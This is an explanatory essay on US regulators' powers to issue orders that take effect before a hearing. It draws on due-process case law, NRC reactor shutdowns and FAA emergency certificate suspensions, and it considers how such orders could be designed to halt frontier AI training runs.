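# Orders that take effect before a hearing: US regulatory models for halting frontier AI training

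## What an order that takes effect before a hearing is, and why US law allows it

An immediately effective order is a government agency order that binds a company or person as soon as the agency issues or serves it, before the recipient has had a hearing. The recipient can object, but only at a post-order hearing, held while the order is in force. Several US regulators have such powers over areas including nuclear plants, pilots, coal mines and share trading. In 2026 members of Congress proposed a similar power over frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, but none of the bills had become law by early December.

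In the ordinary process, an agency that believes a company is breaking the law notifies it in writing, the company answers, a hearing officer takes evidence and decides, the head of the agency may review that decision, and the company can then go to court. The agency usually cannot compel the company to do anything until most of these steps are finished, which can take months. That delay is acceptable in a dispute over paperwork, but not when a dam may fail this week.

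An injunction also stops conduct quickly, but the government has to persuade a judge before anyone must obey. With an immediately effective order, the agency decides alone and any court review comes afterwards. A rule binds a whole class of companies, usually after a period of public comment, whereas an order normally names one recipient and responds to particular facts. Some statutes do let an agency bind a whole industry by order. An applicant refused a licence has not started the activity and waits while it contests the refusal. An immediately effective order interrupts activity already under way, so each day of argument costs the recipient money.

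### The emergency exception to the hearing rule

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the federal government from taking a person's life, liberty or property "without due process of law". The Fourteenth Amendment puts the same limit on states and cities. Companies count as persons for this purpose, and property can include a professional licence, a job running a bank or the use of a mine. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining & Reclamation Association* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court said that due process ordinarily requires some kind of hearing before the government takes away a significant property interest, but that an emergency can justify acting first. It cited a line of its own decisions going back to 1908.

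The 1908 case, *North American Cold Storage Company v. City of Chicago*, began two years earlier, when Chicago health inspectors went to a cold storage warehouse and demanded forty-seven barrels of poultry, which they said had gone bad, so that they could destroy it. A city ordinance told inspectors to seize and destroy rotten food on the spot and did not provide for a hearing. The company refused. It said that the poultry was sound and would in any case keep for three months in storage, so the city had ample time to hear the owner. The company lost in the U.S. Supreme Court. The justices left it largely to the legislature to judge whether unfit food called for action without a hearing. They also noted that if the city waited, someone would have to guard the barrels, at some expense, and the guard might fail.

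The Court considered this fair because the owner could later sue the people who had destroyed the food. The inspectors' finding would not bind the owner in that suit, and the officials would have to pay damages unless they convinced a jury that the food had been unfit to eat. The company's lawyer objected that destroying the poultry would also destroy the evidence for any such suit. The closest the opinion comes to an answer is that the officials would bear the burden of proof, so they would have to show what had been in the barrels.

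The inspectors had gone further and shut the whole warehouse, which held about $2 million of goods, until the company gave up the barrels. The emergency power over the dangerous barrels did not cover everything else on the premises, and the Court said that shutting the warehouse seemed "arbitrary and wholly indefensible", although the company had chosen not to press the point.

Officials can be allowed to seize a product before a hearing even if it poses no danger to health. Federal food and drug law let them seize a mislabelled product in many places at once, without a hearing, if they had probable cause (reasonable grounds, short of proof) to believe that the label was materially misleading. Over four months, they seized a vitamin product eleven times (Nutrilite Food Supplement, according to the FDA's record of *Mytinger & Casselberry, Inc., v. Oscar R. Ewing*). Nobody claimed that it was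 harmful. The distributor won an injunction in a lower court, but the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against it in *Ewing v. Mytinger & Casselberry, Inc.* (1950). Each seizure had opened a court case about the goods, in which the distributor could have a full hearing. The Court therefore reasoned that officials who found probable cause were only deciding whether to start a case, and it held that the lower court had no jurisdiction to review that finding.

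In *Ewing*, the Court wrote, and later quoted in *Hodel*, that where only property rights are concerned, it is enough that there is "at some stage an opportunity for a hearing and a judicial determination". That sentence is broader than the facts of the case. On its own, it would let an agency do almost anything before a hearing, but the government in *Ewing* had to go to court over every batch it seized. *Ewing* therefore did not approve a procedure in which an agency orders a company to stop and leaves it to the company to challenge the order.

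*Hodel* is the closest of these cases to an AI halt order, because the government was stopping a continuing operation rather than taking goods. Congress passed the Surface Mining Control and Reclamation Act in 1977 partly in response to the 1972 Buffalo Creek flood, when a dam holding back coal waste in West Virginia collapsed, killing 124 people and leaving 4,000 homeless. The Act requires the Secretary of the Interior to order an immediate halt to all or part of a mine's operations when a federal inspection finds a violation that puts the public in immediate danger or threatens significant, imminent environmental harm.

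A mine operator can ask the Secretary for temporary relief from the order, and the Secretary must reply within five days. If the Secretary refuses, the operator can go to court. The operator can also have a full hearing inside the agency and then seek judicial review. The order expires after 30 days unless officials hold a public hearing at or near the mine.

A district court had struck this power down. It thought the criteria were too subjective, and pointed to a company that had won its appeals against three stop orders but still lost a good deal of money. It also wanted the Secretary to reply within 24 hours. The Supreme Court reversed on both points. Under the Act, a reasonable expectation of death or serious injury exists if a rational person would not expose himself to the hazard for as long as the repair would take. The Court found this more specific than the wording of emergency statutes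 it had already upheld. It thought the three mistaken orders showed that the appeals worked. In a footnote, it said that "a pattern of abuse and arbitrary action" by an agency might make a different case, but that three reversals fell far short of that.

A company subject to such an order may find this less reassuring than the Court did. The Act's procedures were hearings and appeals, and the Court described none that would pay an operator for production lost to a mistaken order. The Court also accepted the five-day limit partly because nothing in the record suggested that the Secretary would miss it. Less than four years later, a federal court in Virginia considered a case in which the Secretary had missed it. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary of *Mullins Coal Co. v. Clark* (1985), the court held that the missed deadline made it futile for the company to continue pursuing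 its remedies inside the agency. The ruling removed one obstacle for the company, but only after it had sued. The 30-day limit protects companies better because the order lapses if officials do nothing.

The power still exists in law. Virginia had joined the challenge to the Act, but the Virginia Administrative Code's *Cessation orders* (text of July 2026) requires the state's inspectors to order an immediate stop when they find certain dangerous conditions.

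### How soon the hearing must come

A right to a hearing "at some stage" is worth little if the hearing comes after the order has had its full effect. *Barry v. Barchi* (1979) involved this problem. In June 1976, a urine test found a drug in a harness racing horse after a race at Monticello Raceway in New York. State rules presumed that the trainer, John Barchi, had either given the horse the drug or failed to guard it. He said he was innocent, and two lie-detector tests supported him, but the racing authorities suspended him for 15 days anyway. State law gave him a hearing but set no date for it, allowed the racing board 30 days after the hearing to decide, and kept the suspension in force throughout.

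The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that the state could suspend Barchi before a hearing. The state had an interest in honest racing, and an expert's report of a positive test was enough for probable cause even though nobody had yet challenged it. The suspension was unconstitutional because Barchi was not assured a hearing afterward that would start and finish "without appreciable delay". He was as likely as not to serve all 15 days before the state had to prove anything, and the state offered no reason of its own for delay.

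Nine years later the Court accepted a much longer wait. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, had suspended the president of a small Iowa bank without a hearing while he was under indictment for making false statements to the agency. By statute he could have a hearing within 30 days of asking for one and a decision within 60 days after that. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that a wait of up to 90 days did not, on its face, violate due process. To judge whether a delay is too long, the Court considered the importance of the private interest and the harm that delay does to it, the government's reason for the delay, and how likely the first decision was to be a mistake. It added that the banker also had an interest in the agency not deciding too hastily, since an agency in doubt would probably leave the suspension in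 place.

Courts will not always allow a 90-day wait, though. In the banker's case, an independent grand jury had already found probable cause that he had committed a felony, and the Court gave this great weight. The indictment had also done most of the damage to his reputation before the FDIC suspended him. A regulator that halted a training run based on its own reading of test results would have no such independent finding, and a court might well expect it to hold the hearing sooner. Very short orders can end before any hearing takes place, which was the problem in *Barchi*. A two-week limit gives the developer less protection than it appears to if no hearing can take place within two weeks, because the developer will have served the whole order before anyone tests the evidence.

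### Weighing the interests

For the general question of how much procedure the government owes someone, and when, courts use a test from a case about disability payments. A man named Eldridge had lost his Social Security benefits after officials reviewed his medical file, and he wanted an evidentiary hearing before the payments stopped. Justice Powell (1976), in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, wrote for a majority that turned him down, and set out three factors:

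- the private interest that the official action affects;
- the risk that the existing procedure will take that interest away by mistake, and how far additional safeguards would probably reduce the risk;
- the government's interest, including the money and administrative effort that additional safeguards would cost.

Suppose a city inspector finds sewage coming up through the floor of a restaurant kitchen and closes the place that afternoon. The owner loses a few days' revenue, a real but limited loss. The inspector is unlikely to be wrong about sewage on a floor, so a formal hearing beforehand would catch very few mistakes, and a supervisor's visit the next morning would catch most of them with little effort. The city also has a strong interest in keeping people from eating there. It can therefore close the kitchen now and hear the owner within a day or two. If the inspector had only an anonymous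 phone call to go on, the owner's loss and the city's interest would be the same, but the risk of error would be far higher. Looking at the kitchen first would remove most of that risk with almost no effort, so an order based on the call alone would be hard to defend.

With frontier AI, the argument will probably be about the risk of error. Anyone can see sewage, but judging whether a half-trained model has a dangerous capability depends on tests and their interpretation, and competent people can disagree about both.

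### Licences and the warning that normally comes first

Congress has added to the Constitution's minimum requirements in the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies make rules and decide cases. Section 558(b) bars an agency from issuing any order outside the jurisdiction Congress has delegated to it (National Archives, *Administrative Procedure Act*), so an agency cannot give itself the power to halt training, even if the need seems urgent.

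Section 558(c) protects people and companies that hold a federal licence. Before an agency begins proceedings to suspend or revoke the licence, it must give the holder written notice of the facts or conduct that may warrant the action and an "opportunity to demonstrate or achieve compliance with all lawful requirements" (FindLaw, *5 U.S.C. § 558*). The agency can skip both steps in cases of wilfulness (OpenJurist, *5 USC 558*) or where public health, interest or safety requires it.

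These exceptions only excuse the agency from warning the licensee before it opens a case. Whether its order can take effect before the hearing generally depends on the agency's own statute. Coal mining law makes a similar distinction. For a violation that poses no imminent threat, the Secretary must first issue a notice and set a reasonable time for repair, and orders the mine to stop only if the operator does not make the repair in that time.

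No federal law requires a developer to hold a licence to train an AI model, so section 558(c) does not currently protect frontier developers. If a bill created a halt order without requiring a licence, there would be a warning stage only if the bill included one.

### Stopping a training run

A training run is the long computation, on many chips, that sets an AI model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. To stop a run, staff end the job on the computers running it, leaving the chips idle or free for other work. Training software normally saves copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints, at intervals, and the developer can later resume from the latest one. The developer loses the computation done since that checkpoint, plus the time, which may be expensive when thousands of chips are waiting and competitors are still working. Stopping a run is much easier to undo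 than destroying someone's poultry, but an order to stop is also easier to get around, because the checkpoint remains. Unless the order also prohibits it, the developer could copy the checkpoint, continue training it on other machines, or use the unreleased model within the company.

The statutes behind immediately effective orders differ on eight points, and a halt order for a training run would need an answer on each:

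- What triggers the order: a broken rule, a danger, or both together?
- Who decides? It may be an inspector on the spot, the head of an agency or a cabinet secretary.
- How much evidence must the agency have? Some must show adequate evidence, which is more than suspicion and less than full proof, to keep an order in force.
- How far does the order reach? A single-operator order binds one named company or person, and an industry-wide order binds everyone who uses a given product or practice.
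- How long does it last? A duration cap makes an order lapse after a fixed time unless the agency takes a further step, but an agency may be able to defeat the cap with successive orders on the same facts.
- How soon can the recipient contest it, and before whom? This includes whether anyone can grant a stay, which suspends the order during the contest, and whether a court will hear the case before the government sues to enforce the order (pre-enforcement review).
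- Does the government pay if the order was a mistake?
- What is the penalty for disobeying?

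## Nuclear plants: the immediately effective order and the motion to set it aside

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects civilian nuclear plants in the United States. Its written procedure for immediately effective orders, in section 2.202 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 2.202), settles most of the eight points. The NRC (2015) explained, in a rule clarifying how recipients can challenge these orders, that the section has included them since 1962 under authority from the Atomic Energy Act.

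An executive order of May 2025 required a "wholesale revision" of the NRC's rules (NRC, 2026), and the agency amended section 2.202 itself on March 30, 2026. The text in force that July still has the burdens and steps that the agency confirmed in 2015 (eCFR, *Orders*, 2026).

### From the order to a ruling

The Commission can issue an order to a licensee or anyone else under its jurisdiction. A senior official usually signs it. The official must describe either the violations or the "potentially hazardous conditions" behind the order, so a company that has broken no rule can still receive one. The order takes effect at once if the official finds, for stated reasons, that public health, safety or interest requires it, or that a violation was wilful, even if nobody is in urgent danger.

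The recipient normally has 20 days to answer under oath, admitting or denying each charge, and can demand a hearing on whether the order should stand. The hearing is supposed to be quick, but the presiding officer (a licensing board or an administrative law judge) can postpone it for good cause. NRC's *Revisions to Procedures to Issue Orders* (1990), which first proposed this arrangement, gave a criminal investigation as its example of good cause. Such an investigation can take far longer than a company can afford to stand idle.

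The recipient can therefore also file a separate motion to set aside the order's immediate effect while the hearing is pending:

1. The recipient files the motion with its answer or earlier. It must include affidavits or other evidence that the order rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error".
2. NRC staff respond in writing within five days of receiving the motion.
3. The presiding officer decides on the documents or, if it would help, hears live witnesses. Neither side can use subpoenas or demand the other's files.
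4. The presiding officer rules "expeditiously". The regulation gives no number of days, but the NRC has said that it generally expects a ruling within 15.
5. If the presiding officer upholds the immediate effect, that is the agency's final decision on the point. A ruling for the recipient goes to the commissioners and has no effect until they act.

The recipient must obey the order throughout this process. The presiding officer may not grant a stay at any stage, and there is no limit on how long the order can last. The regulation also sets no deadline for the commissioners to act on a ruling in the recipient's favour, so a company can win its motion and remain shut down. The coal mining procedure in *Hodel*, with its five-day deadline and 30-day limit, was less burdensome for operators.

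### Adequate evidence, and who must produce it

The 2015 rule grew partly out of the case of David Geisen, a former employee of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant. In 2006 the NRC barred him from the industry for five years, alleging that he had knowingly helped give it inaccurate information. Geisen never contested his order's immediate effect, but one of the judges in his case worried that the regulation's wording might require a recipient to prove the order baseless. The NRC rejected that reading. The recipient must present evidence against the order, and the staff must then persuade the presiding officer that adequate evidence supports both the order and its immediate effect.

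This gives the recipient limited protection, because adequate evidence is a low standard. The staff meet it if reasonably trustworthy information would lead a reasonably cautious person to believe that the charges are true or that the action is necessary. The NRC modelled the standard on probable cause, which is the standard for an arrest or a search warrant. It also cited court decisions that let agencies suspend companies from bidding on government contracts on the same basis.

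In its 1990 proposal, the agency wrote that an affidavit from one knowledgeable official could be enough, even if the official had no firsthand knowledge of the facts. The presiding officer was not to weigh the staff's evidence against the recipient's, and had to draw every inference in the staff's favour. A company with the better evidence could lose the motion and then win the hearing months later. The FRONTIER Act, an AI bill before Congress in 2026, uses the same standard.

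In 2005 a licensing board stated the standard as a two-part test, which the NRC quoted in 2015. The staff must have adequate evidence that the recipient violated a requirement, and that the violation was wilful or posed a risk that called for immediate action. Taken literally, the first part conflicts with the regulation, which allows orders about dangers that no rule covers. The 1990 proposal expressly mentioned cases with no violation. This conflict matters little for reactors, since the NRC has rules about almost every part of a plant. AI training has few binding rules, so Congress would have to say clearly whether danger alone is enough to justify an immediately effective order.

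### Five reactors and a faulty sum

On March 13, 1979, the NRC ordered five reactors into cold shutdown, in which the chain reaction has stopped and the cooling water is below its boiling point. They were Beaver Valley 1 in Pennsylvania, FitzPatrick in New York, Maine Yankee in Maine, and Surry 1 and 2 in Virginia. The companies had 48 hours to comply and 20 days to answer. The engineering firm Stone and Webster had checked safety-related pipes at all five with a computer program that combined earthquake forces incorrectly.

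An earthquake shakes a pipe sideways and up and down. The program calculated the load from each motion separately, then added the two with their plus and minus signs, so loads in opposite directions offset each other. Harold Denton (1979), the NRC official who signed the orders, wrote that this was acceptable only in a far more complex analysis that followed the motions through time. If one motion pushes on a support with a force of 10 and the other pulls with a force of 8, the program would report a load of 2. But the two peaks may not come at the same moment or in opposite directions, so engineers should either add their sizes, which gives 18, or take the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives about 13.

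The time from discovery to order was five days if discovery means learning the cause, and more than four months if it means the first report of a related design error. According to a chronology that the NRC (1979) sent to a Virginia congressman, Beaver Valley's owner reported that error on October 26, 1978, and mentioned in December that two computer programs gave different results. NRC staff repeatedly asked why and got no useful explanation, partly because they did not have the computer runs in front of them. NRC staff learned the cause at a meeting on March 8. The next day the owner stopped its reactor voluntarily, and the NRC learned that the other four had the same problem.

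The evidence was incomplete on March 13. NRC staff had spent the previous three days in Stone and Webster's Boston offices, where engineers had redone only some of Beaver Valley's calculations. The new results showed that several safety systems would exceed their permitted stress in an earthquake, a few of them even in the milder kind that might well happen during a plant's lifetime. An earthquake could both break a cooling pipe and disable the equipment meant to deal with the break. The staff inferred the danger at the other plants from the use of the same calculation method.

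The chairman of the NRC (1979) noted in a letter to Representative John Dingell that Stone and Webster's witnesses had told Congress the agency had safe alternatives, including running the reactors at lower power and keeping an earthquake watch. According to an NRC (2020) catalogue summary, the agency replied that none of the alternatives would have dealt with the situation adequately.

*Answers to Commissioner Ahearne's Questions*, an April memo by an NRC official, Kenneke (1979), estimated when each plant might restart and what it cost to replace its electricity. The memo called the dates little more than educated guesses, and all of them proved too early.

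| Reactor | Restart estimate in April | NRC lifted the shutdown | Days after the order | Replacement power per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maine Yankee | end of April | May 24 | 72 | $450,000 |
| Beaver Valley 1 | mid to late May | August 8 | 148 | $160,000 |
| FitzPatrick | late May or early June | August 14 | 154 | $435,000 |
| Surry 1 | late May or early June | August 22 (probably) | 162 | $340,000 |

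The Surry date comes from an NRC (2020) catalogue entry that does not name the plant. Surry 1 is the only likely match because Surry 2 had already closed to have its steam generators replaced. At these rates, replacement power for the four reactors in the table cost about $180 million, and the orders provided no compensation to the owners.

The reanalysis found fewer problems than the staff had feared, at least at two of the plants. Maine Yankee had to strengthen two pipe supports because of their flexible base plates, according to NRC's *Termination of Order to Show Cause* (1979). Denton's deputy recorded in NRC's *Order* of August 14 that engineers at FitzPatrick had checked 608 supports and had to modify 29, only a few of them because of significantly higher loads. The NRC let FitzPatrick restart with 381 supports still unchecked. The owner had to finish the analysis within 60 days and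 shut the plant down if its instruments registered even a slight earthquake. After its order ended, Beaver Valley had one further obstacle, a question about electrical equipment, which Rehm (1979) described in *Weekly Information Report* as settled the next day.

Kenneke's memo estimated that each site would have an earthquake of the milder kind once every 200 to 400 years. The chance of one during a five-month shutdown was therefore about one or two in a thousand. That risk was small, but an earthquake could have caused a reactor to lose its coolant while its emergency systems were damaged. The NRC's lawyers also advised that the agency had no authority to weigh broad economic costs, such as extra oil imports, against the minimum level of safety. Given what the staff knew on March 13, the orders were defensible and would easily have met the adequate-evidence standard the agency adopted later.

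Neither Maine Yankee's owner nor FitzPatrick's asked for a hearing. Redoing the calculations was a more direct way to restart. Kenneke noticed that the companies preferred refining their calculations to altering pipe supports, apparently because they feared that a physical change would count as a plant modification and require a hearing before restart.

### Peach Bottom and the problem of when to restart

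In March 1987 the NRC received information that control-room operators at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania had been sleeping on duty. Its inquiries indicated that operators had slept or been inattentive for at least five months, particularly on the night shift. On March 31, about a week after receiving the first information, the agency ordered the plant's running reactor to shut down and the other, already stopped for refuelling, to stay closed. The first reactor to restart did so in the spring of 1989, about two years after the order.

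To restart Peach Bottom, its owner had to convince the NRC that the plant's operators and managers had changed. No calculation could show this, and the agency had no settled test for it. *Nuclear Regulation* (1989), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found the NRC's restart decisions reasonable but concluded that the agency needed criteria for making them. Congress had also asked the GAO to examine why the NRC had let the plant keep operating despite its history of problems. An order to stop training an AI model could face the same difficulty if it did not say what the developer had to demonstrate before resuming.

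### Joseph Shea's ban

Joseph Shea was a vice president of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility with several nuclear plants. On August 24, 2020, NRC staff banned him from NRC-licensed work for five years, effective immediately. They alleged that he had placed an employee, Beth Wetzel, on leave and then dismissed her, partly because she had raised concerns about a "chilled work environment", where people are afraid to report problems. NRC rules protect employees who raise such concerns.

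The staff justified the immediate effect by citing the seriousness of the issues, Shea's broad influence at TVA and the deliberate nature of his actions. The dispute dated from 2018, and the agency's investigators finished in January 2020, but the staff took about seven more months to issue the order. The staff's reasons do not explain why, after that delay, the order could not wait for a hearing.

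On September 22, Shea filed a motion to set aside the order's immediate effect. The staff answered six days later, and both sides filed again in October. The licensing board ruled on November 3, six weeks after the motion and well beyond the 15 days the NRC had said it generally expected. In the NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (2020), the board decided for Shea by two votes to one.

The staff had charged Shea with deliberate misconduct, and the majority held that this charge required adequate evidence that he knew he was causing TVA to break the rule against retaliation. The staff conceded that they had no direct evidence of his intent. Before the dismissal, a TVA review board had concluded that the company could dismiss Wetzel for non-discriminatory reasons, and TVA's lawyers had separately found that she had violated company policy. The staff called these reviews a cover and said they would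 prove it later, but the majority replied that a promise of future proof was not evidence.

Judge Froehlich dissented. He thought the investigation report, which contained sworn statements from more than twenty people, easily met a standard meant to resemble probable cause. In his view, the majority had demanded proof of Shea's state of mind and had started weighing documents whose value should have been decided at the full hearing.

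The majority had the better argument about knowledge. The misconduct rule covers acts that a person knows would cause a violation, and in 2015 the NRC had declined to extend it to people who deliberately avoid finding out. The dissent's treatment of the evidence was closer to the agency's 1990 proposal, which gave the staff the benefit of every inference. Orders that depend on a person's intent are likely to produce this kind of dispute, whereas in the 1979 cases nobody had to show that Stone and Webster had meant to add the loads incorrectly.

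The ban remained in force after Shea won. The board had no power to suspend the ban, so it referred its ruling to the commissioners, and the ruling could not take effect until they acted. Ten weeks after the order, he was still excluded from nuclear work on charges that the board had found were based on suspicion. He remained employed at TVA, in a post unrelated to its licensed activities. The board rejected his claim that the procedure violated due process, noting that the NRC had accepted, when it wrote the rules, that people might lose their jobs while a case was pending.

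### Why the NRC can use the power

The NRC could act within days in 1979 partly because it had licensed all five reactors. Staff searched their records for other plants that had used the same technique, and they knew which company was responsible for each. A company also cannot escape the NRC's authority by giving up its licence. In March 1979 the Nuclear Engineering Company announced that it had terminated its licence for a radioactive waste site near Sheffield, Illinois. Inspectors found no guards, a fence in need of repair, and some buried waste exposed in sinkholes. The NRC ordered the company to resume its duties immediately.

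The commissioners upheld that order in the NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (1979), asking only whether the official who issued it had abused his discretion. They accepted that a danger could justify immediate action before it caused harm, because nobody could recall radioactive material once it had left the site. The same reasoning would apply to a stolen AI model.

The NRC also has inspectors based at plants, who can check conditions there without relying on the owner's account. According to the agency, it was carrying out a plan in 1979 to place resident inspectors at every operating reactor. These inspectors do not catch everything. Operators at Peach Bottom slept on duty for months before the NRC acted, and the pipe calculations needed specialists in an engineering firm's office. The NRC may have fewer inspectors in future. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *Up & Atom* (2026) reported revisions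 that reflected a cut of about 38% in safety inspection resources.

Denton could tell the companies what to do in one sentence because operators already knew how to bring a reactor to cold shutdown. They do it for refuelling and repairs, and the NRC can check that a plant is in cold shutdown. A developer can stop a training run faster than an operator can cool a reactor, but there is no agreed equivalent of cold shutdown for the checkpoint that remains.

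## Pilots and airlines: emergency suspension of a certificate and the sixty-day appeal

The NRC both issues its orders and judges them, but in aviation two agencies divide this work. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies pilots, mechanics, airlines and repair shops, and can suspend or revoke a certificate with immediate effect. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), best known for investigating accidents, hears the appeal. Since 2000, the certificate holder has also been able to ask the Board to rule within five days on whether there is an emergency.

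### An order four days after a crash

On April 10, 2025, a sightseeing helicopter operated by New York Helicopter Charter crashed into the Hudson River, killing the pilot and all five passengers. The FAA's *Emergency Order of Suspension* (2025) recounts what followed. On April 13, the FAA called the company's director of operations, Jason Costello, and asked the company to stop flying until the investigations were complete. He agreed and confirmed by email about half an hour later. Sixteen minutes after that, the chief executive, Michael Roth, wrote to the FAA that he had not authorised a halt and that Costello no longer worked there. The FAA suspended the company's certificate the next day.

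The FAA based the order on a violation that was easy to verify. Its rules required the company to have a qualified director of operations, and the company had just dismissed its director. In the order, the FAA did not blame the company for the crash, which investigators had only begun to examine. The FAA suspected that Roth had fired Costello for making a safety decision, but it could show that the post was empty without proving Roth's motive. The NRC's staff had no such simple fact to rely on in Joseph Shea's case.

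The company had to surrender its certificate at once or face a penalty of up to $17,062 a day. The suspension had no end date and would last until the company established its "qualifications". Apart from the vacant post, the order did not list what the company would have to show. On the same day, the FAA (2025) announced a comprehensive review of the company's operations.

### The timetable

In an ordinary case, the FAA sends a notice of the charges, and the certificate holder has 15 days to respond, according to the eCFR's *Certificate actions appealable to the National Transportation Safety Board*. If the FAA then issues an order, the holder has 20 days to appeal. The NTSB's *How to file an Appeal* explains that a timely appeal postpones the order until a law judge or the Board decides the case, so a pilot can keep flying in the meantime.

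Section 44709(e) of Title 49 of the U.S. Code, *Amendments, modifications, suspensions, and revocations of certificates*, reverses this in an emergency. An order takes effect immediately if the FAA Administrator advises the Board that an emergency exists and that safety requires it. The FAA must still tell the holder its reasons, but it does not have to hear the holder's answer first. The Administrator has delegated the power to issue these orders to the agency's senior lawyers, and the chief counsel's name is on the New York order.

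The detailed deadlines are in part 821 of Title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The table shows how they would apply to the New York order if the company received it on April 14 and petitioned on the last possible day.

| Step | Time allowed | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| FAA serves the order, which takes effect | none | April 14, 2025 |
| Holder petitions for review of the emergency | 2 days after receiving the order | April 16 |
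| FAA replies | 2 days after the petition | April 18 |
| Law judge rules on the emergency | 5 days after the petition | April 21 |
| Holder appeals against the order itself | 10 days after service | April 24, but the petition already counts as an appeal |
| FAA files its formal complaint | 3 days after the ruling on the petition | April 24 |
| Holder answers the complaint | 5 days after the complaint | April 29 |
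| Hearing before a law judge | 30 days after the appeal | May 16 |
| Board's final decision | 60 days after the appeal | June 15 |

The Board cannot extend the two-day limit. A certificate holder that misses it can still appeal within ten days, but the order stays in force during the appeal. Hearings typically last a day or two, according to the NTSB's *How to file Emergency Appeals*, and the judge announces a decision at the end. Either side then has two days to appeal to the full Board and five more to file a brief, and the other side has seven days to reply. If the hearing is on the thirtieth day, the full Board has about 16 days left to decide. The holder can waive the fast schedule to gain time to prepare, but then waits longer under the order.

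### What the second agency decides

At the hearing, both sides present evidence and cross-examine witnesses, and the Board does not have to accept the FAA's findings of fact. Until 2012 it generally had to accept the FAA's interpretation of aviation rules, but Congress removed that requirement. The Board can reverse the order, change it, or replace a suspension with a fine. The holder can then challenge the Board's ruling in court. The FAA can do so only if it decides the ruling will significantly hamper its work.

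The five-day review is much narrower. One law judge decides it on paper, without a hearing, and must assume that the FAA's factual allegations are true. The judge asks whether, on those facts, putting the order on hold during the appeal would probably compromise safety. Suppose the FAA alleges that a mechanic signed for repairs he never made. He cannot win at this stage by proving that he made them, but he might by showing that he is in hospital and cannot work on any aircraft for the next two months.

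If the judge finds no emergency, the order is suspended for the rest of the appeal, and the FAA cannot appeal that ruling to the full Board. This is much better for the recipient than the NRC's procedure, under which Shea won a similar ruling from a licensing board but stayed banned while the commissioners considered it. The NRC's procedure is better for the recipient on evidence, because NRC staff must show adequate evidence for their charges at this early stage, while the FAA need only have made allegations that would be serious if true.

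### Why Congress added the five-day review

Before 2000, the Board could not review the Administrator's declaration of an emergency. It only had to decide the whole appeal within 60 days. A pilot could ask a federal court to intervene, but the court would do so only if the declaration was arbitrary or an abuse of discretion.

The campaign for a quicker check began with Bob Hoover, a famous air-show pilot. AVweb's *The "Hoover Dam"*, an article sharply critical of the FAA, recounts his case. In 1992 FAA inspectors watched Hoover perform in Oklahoma City, and two months later they reported that he had flown badly and seemed frail. Doctors examined him that December at the FAA's request and found him fit, but the agency grounded him in April 1993. Doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles then examined him and agreed he was fit, while two doctors at Georgetown supported the FAA without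 examining him. The FAA returned his medical certificate, which a pilot needs to fly, and immediately revoked it again in December 1993.

Senator James Inhofe took up Hoover's case and those of other pilots. One was Ted Stewart, an American Airlines captain who received an emergency revocation order in 1996. According to Inhofe, the order included an alleged violation from about seventeen years earlier, and Stewart had no other violations in between. His employer gave him a desk job while he fought the order, but many pilots would have lost their income.

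Inhofe also asked Congress's auditors, the GAO, for figures. *Aviation Safety* (1998) counted 3,742 emergency orders among the enforcement cases that the FAA closed in fiscal years 1990 through 1997. In half of them, the FAA issued the order more than about four months after learning of the violation, and in some, over two years after. Certificate holders could keep flying or repairing aircraft in the meantime. If a pilot could safely fly for that long, it is hard to see why he could not fly for another 60 days while the Board heard his appeal.

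The FAA replied that it had decided in 1990 that people who were not qualified to hold a certificate should generally lose it at once, rather than after a long appeal. Under this policy, an unqualified holder was an emergency whether or not an accident seemed imminent. The FAA issued 184 emergency revocations in fiscal year 1990 and between 264 and 382 in each later year. Officials also told the GAO that some investigations took a long time because they involved falsified records or other complications. A four-month delay is easier to defend if the agency spent it establishing the facts than if it already knew them, but the GAO did not examine individual cases to find out which was more common.

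The FAA was usually right about the violations. More than three-quarters of the cases ended in a suspension or revocation, and the agency dropped fewer than 5% because it found no violation or too little evidence. Critics mainly objected to its use of emergency powers when there was no urgency. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), which lobbied for a change, accepted in its *Issue Brief* that the FAA needed the power for real threats to safety.

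A U.S. House subcommittee held a hearing on the orders in August 1998. On April 5, 2000, Congress added the five-day review in section 716 of Public Law 106-181, and pilots called it the Hoover Bill.

### Whether the review works

In the first six months, holders filed 24 petitions and won none. The Board rejected six on procedural grounds, including two that lacked a copy of the FAA's order, and a judge denied the other 18. AVweb's writer asked William Fowler, the chief judge who had handled all 24, what circumstances could justify granting one. He replied that "it would be hard to think of any" because the Administrator had broad discretion and he could not review her facts.

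Some of these cases were stale, like those that had prompted the law. The FAA accused a charter pilot named Esser of flying 13 trips for hire in January 1999 after his medical certificate had expired. When it revoked his pilot's certificate about 17 months later, he again had a valid medical certificate. Fowler held that "emergency" could also mean a serious situation, "without regard to time sensitivity". Under that definition, delay hardly matters, so the review can do little about stale cases.

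Another petition came from Baird, a flight dispatcher at Continental Airlines. In March 2000, the FAA questioned whether her university had recorded enough hours of training for her. She promptly sent certified details showing that she had done the training. The FAA did not reply for about five months and then suspended her certificate as an emergency. Fowler called this "quite dismaying" but upheld the order. The procedure required him to accept the FAA's statement that her qualifications could not be proven, so he could not use her documents, which might have settled the question.

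The Board has since loosened the test slightly. At first, a holder had to show that the Administrator had abused her discretion. Under a 2003 rule, the judge instead asks whether a stay would probably compromise safety. The Board also used that rule to leave the decision to a single judge, reasoning that a second review would be hard to fit into five days. Judges have granted some petitions under the new test, including one involving a refused drug test, but AOPA said in 2011 that the FAA was still winning 95% of these challenges.

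Because the judge assumes that the FAA's allegations are true, a high success rate for the agency is not evidence that they are. The FAA might simply choose its cases well, but Baird's case shows how a certificate holder with good evidence could still lose.

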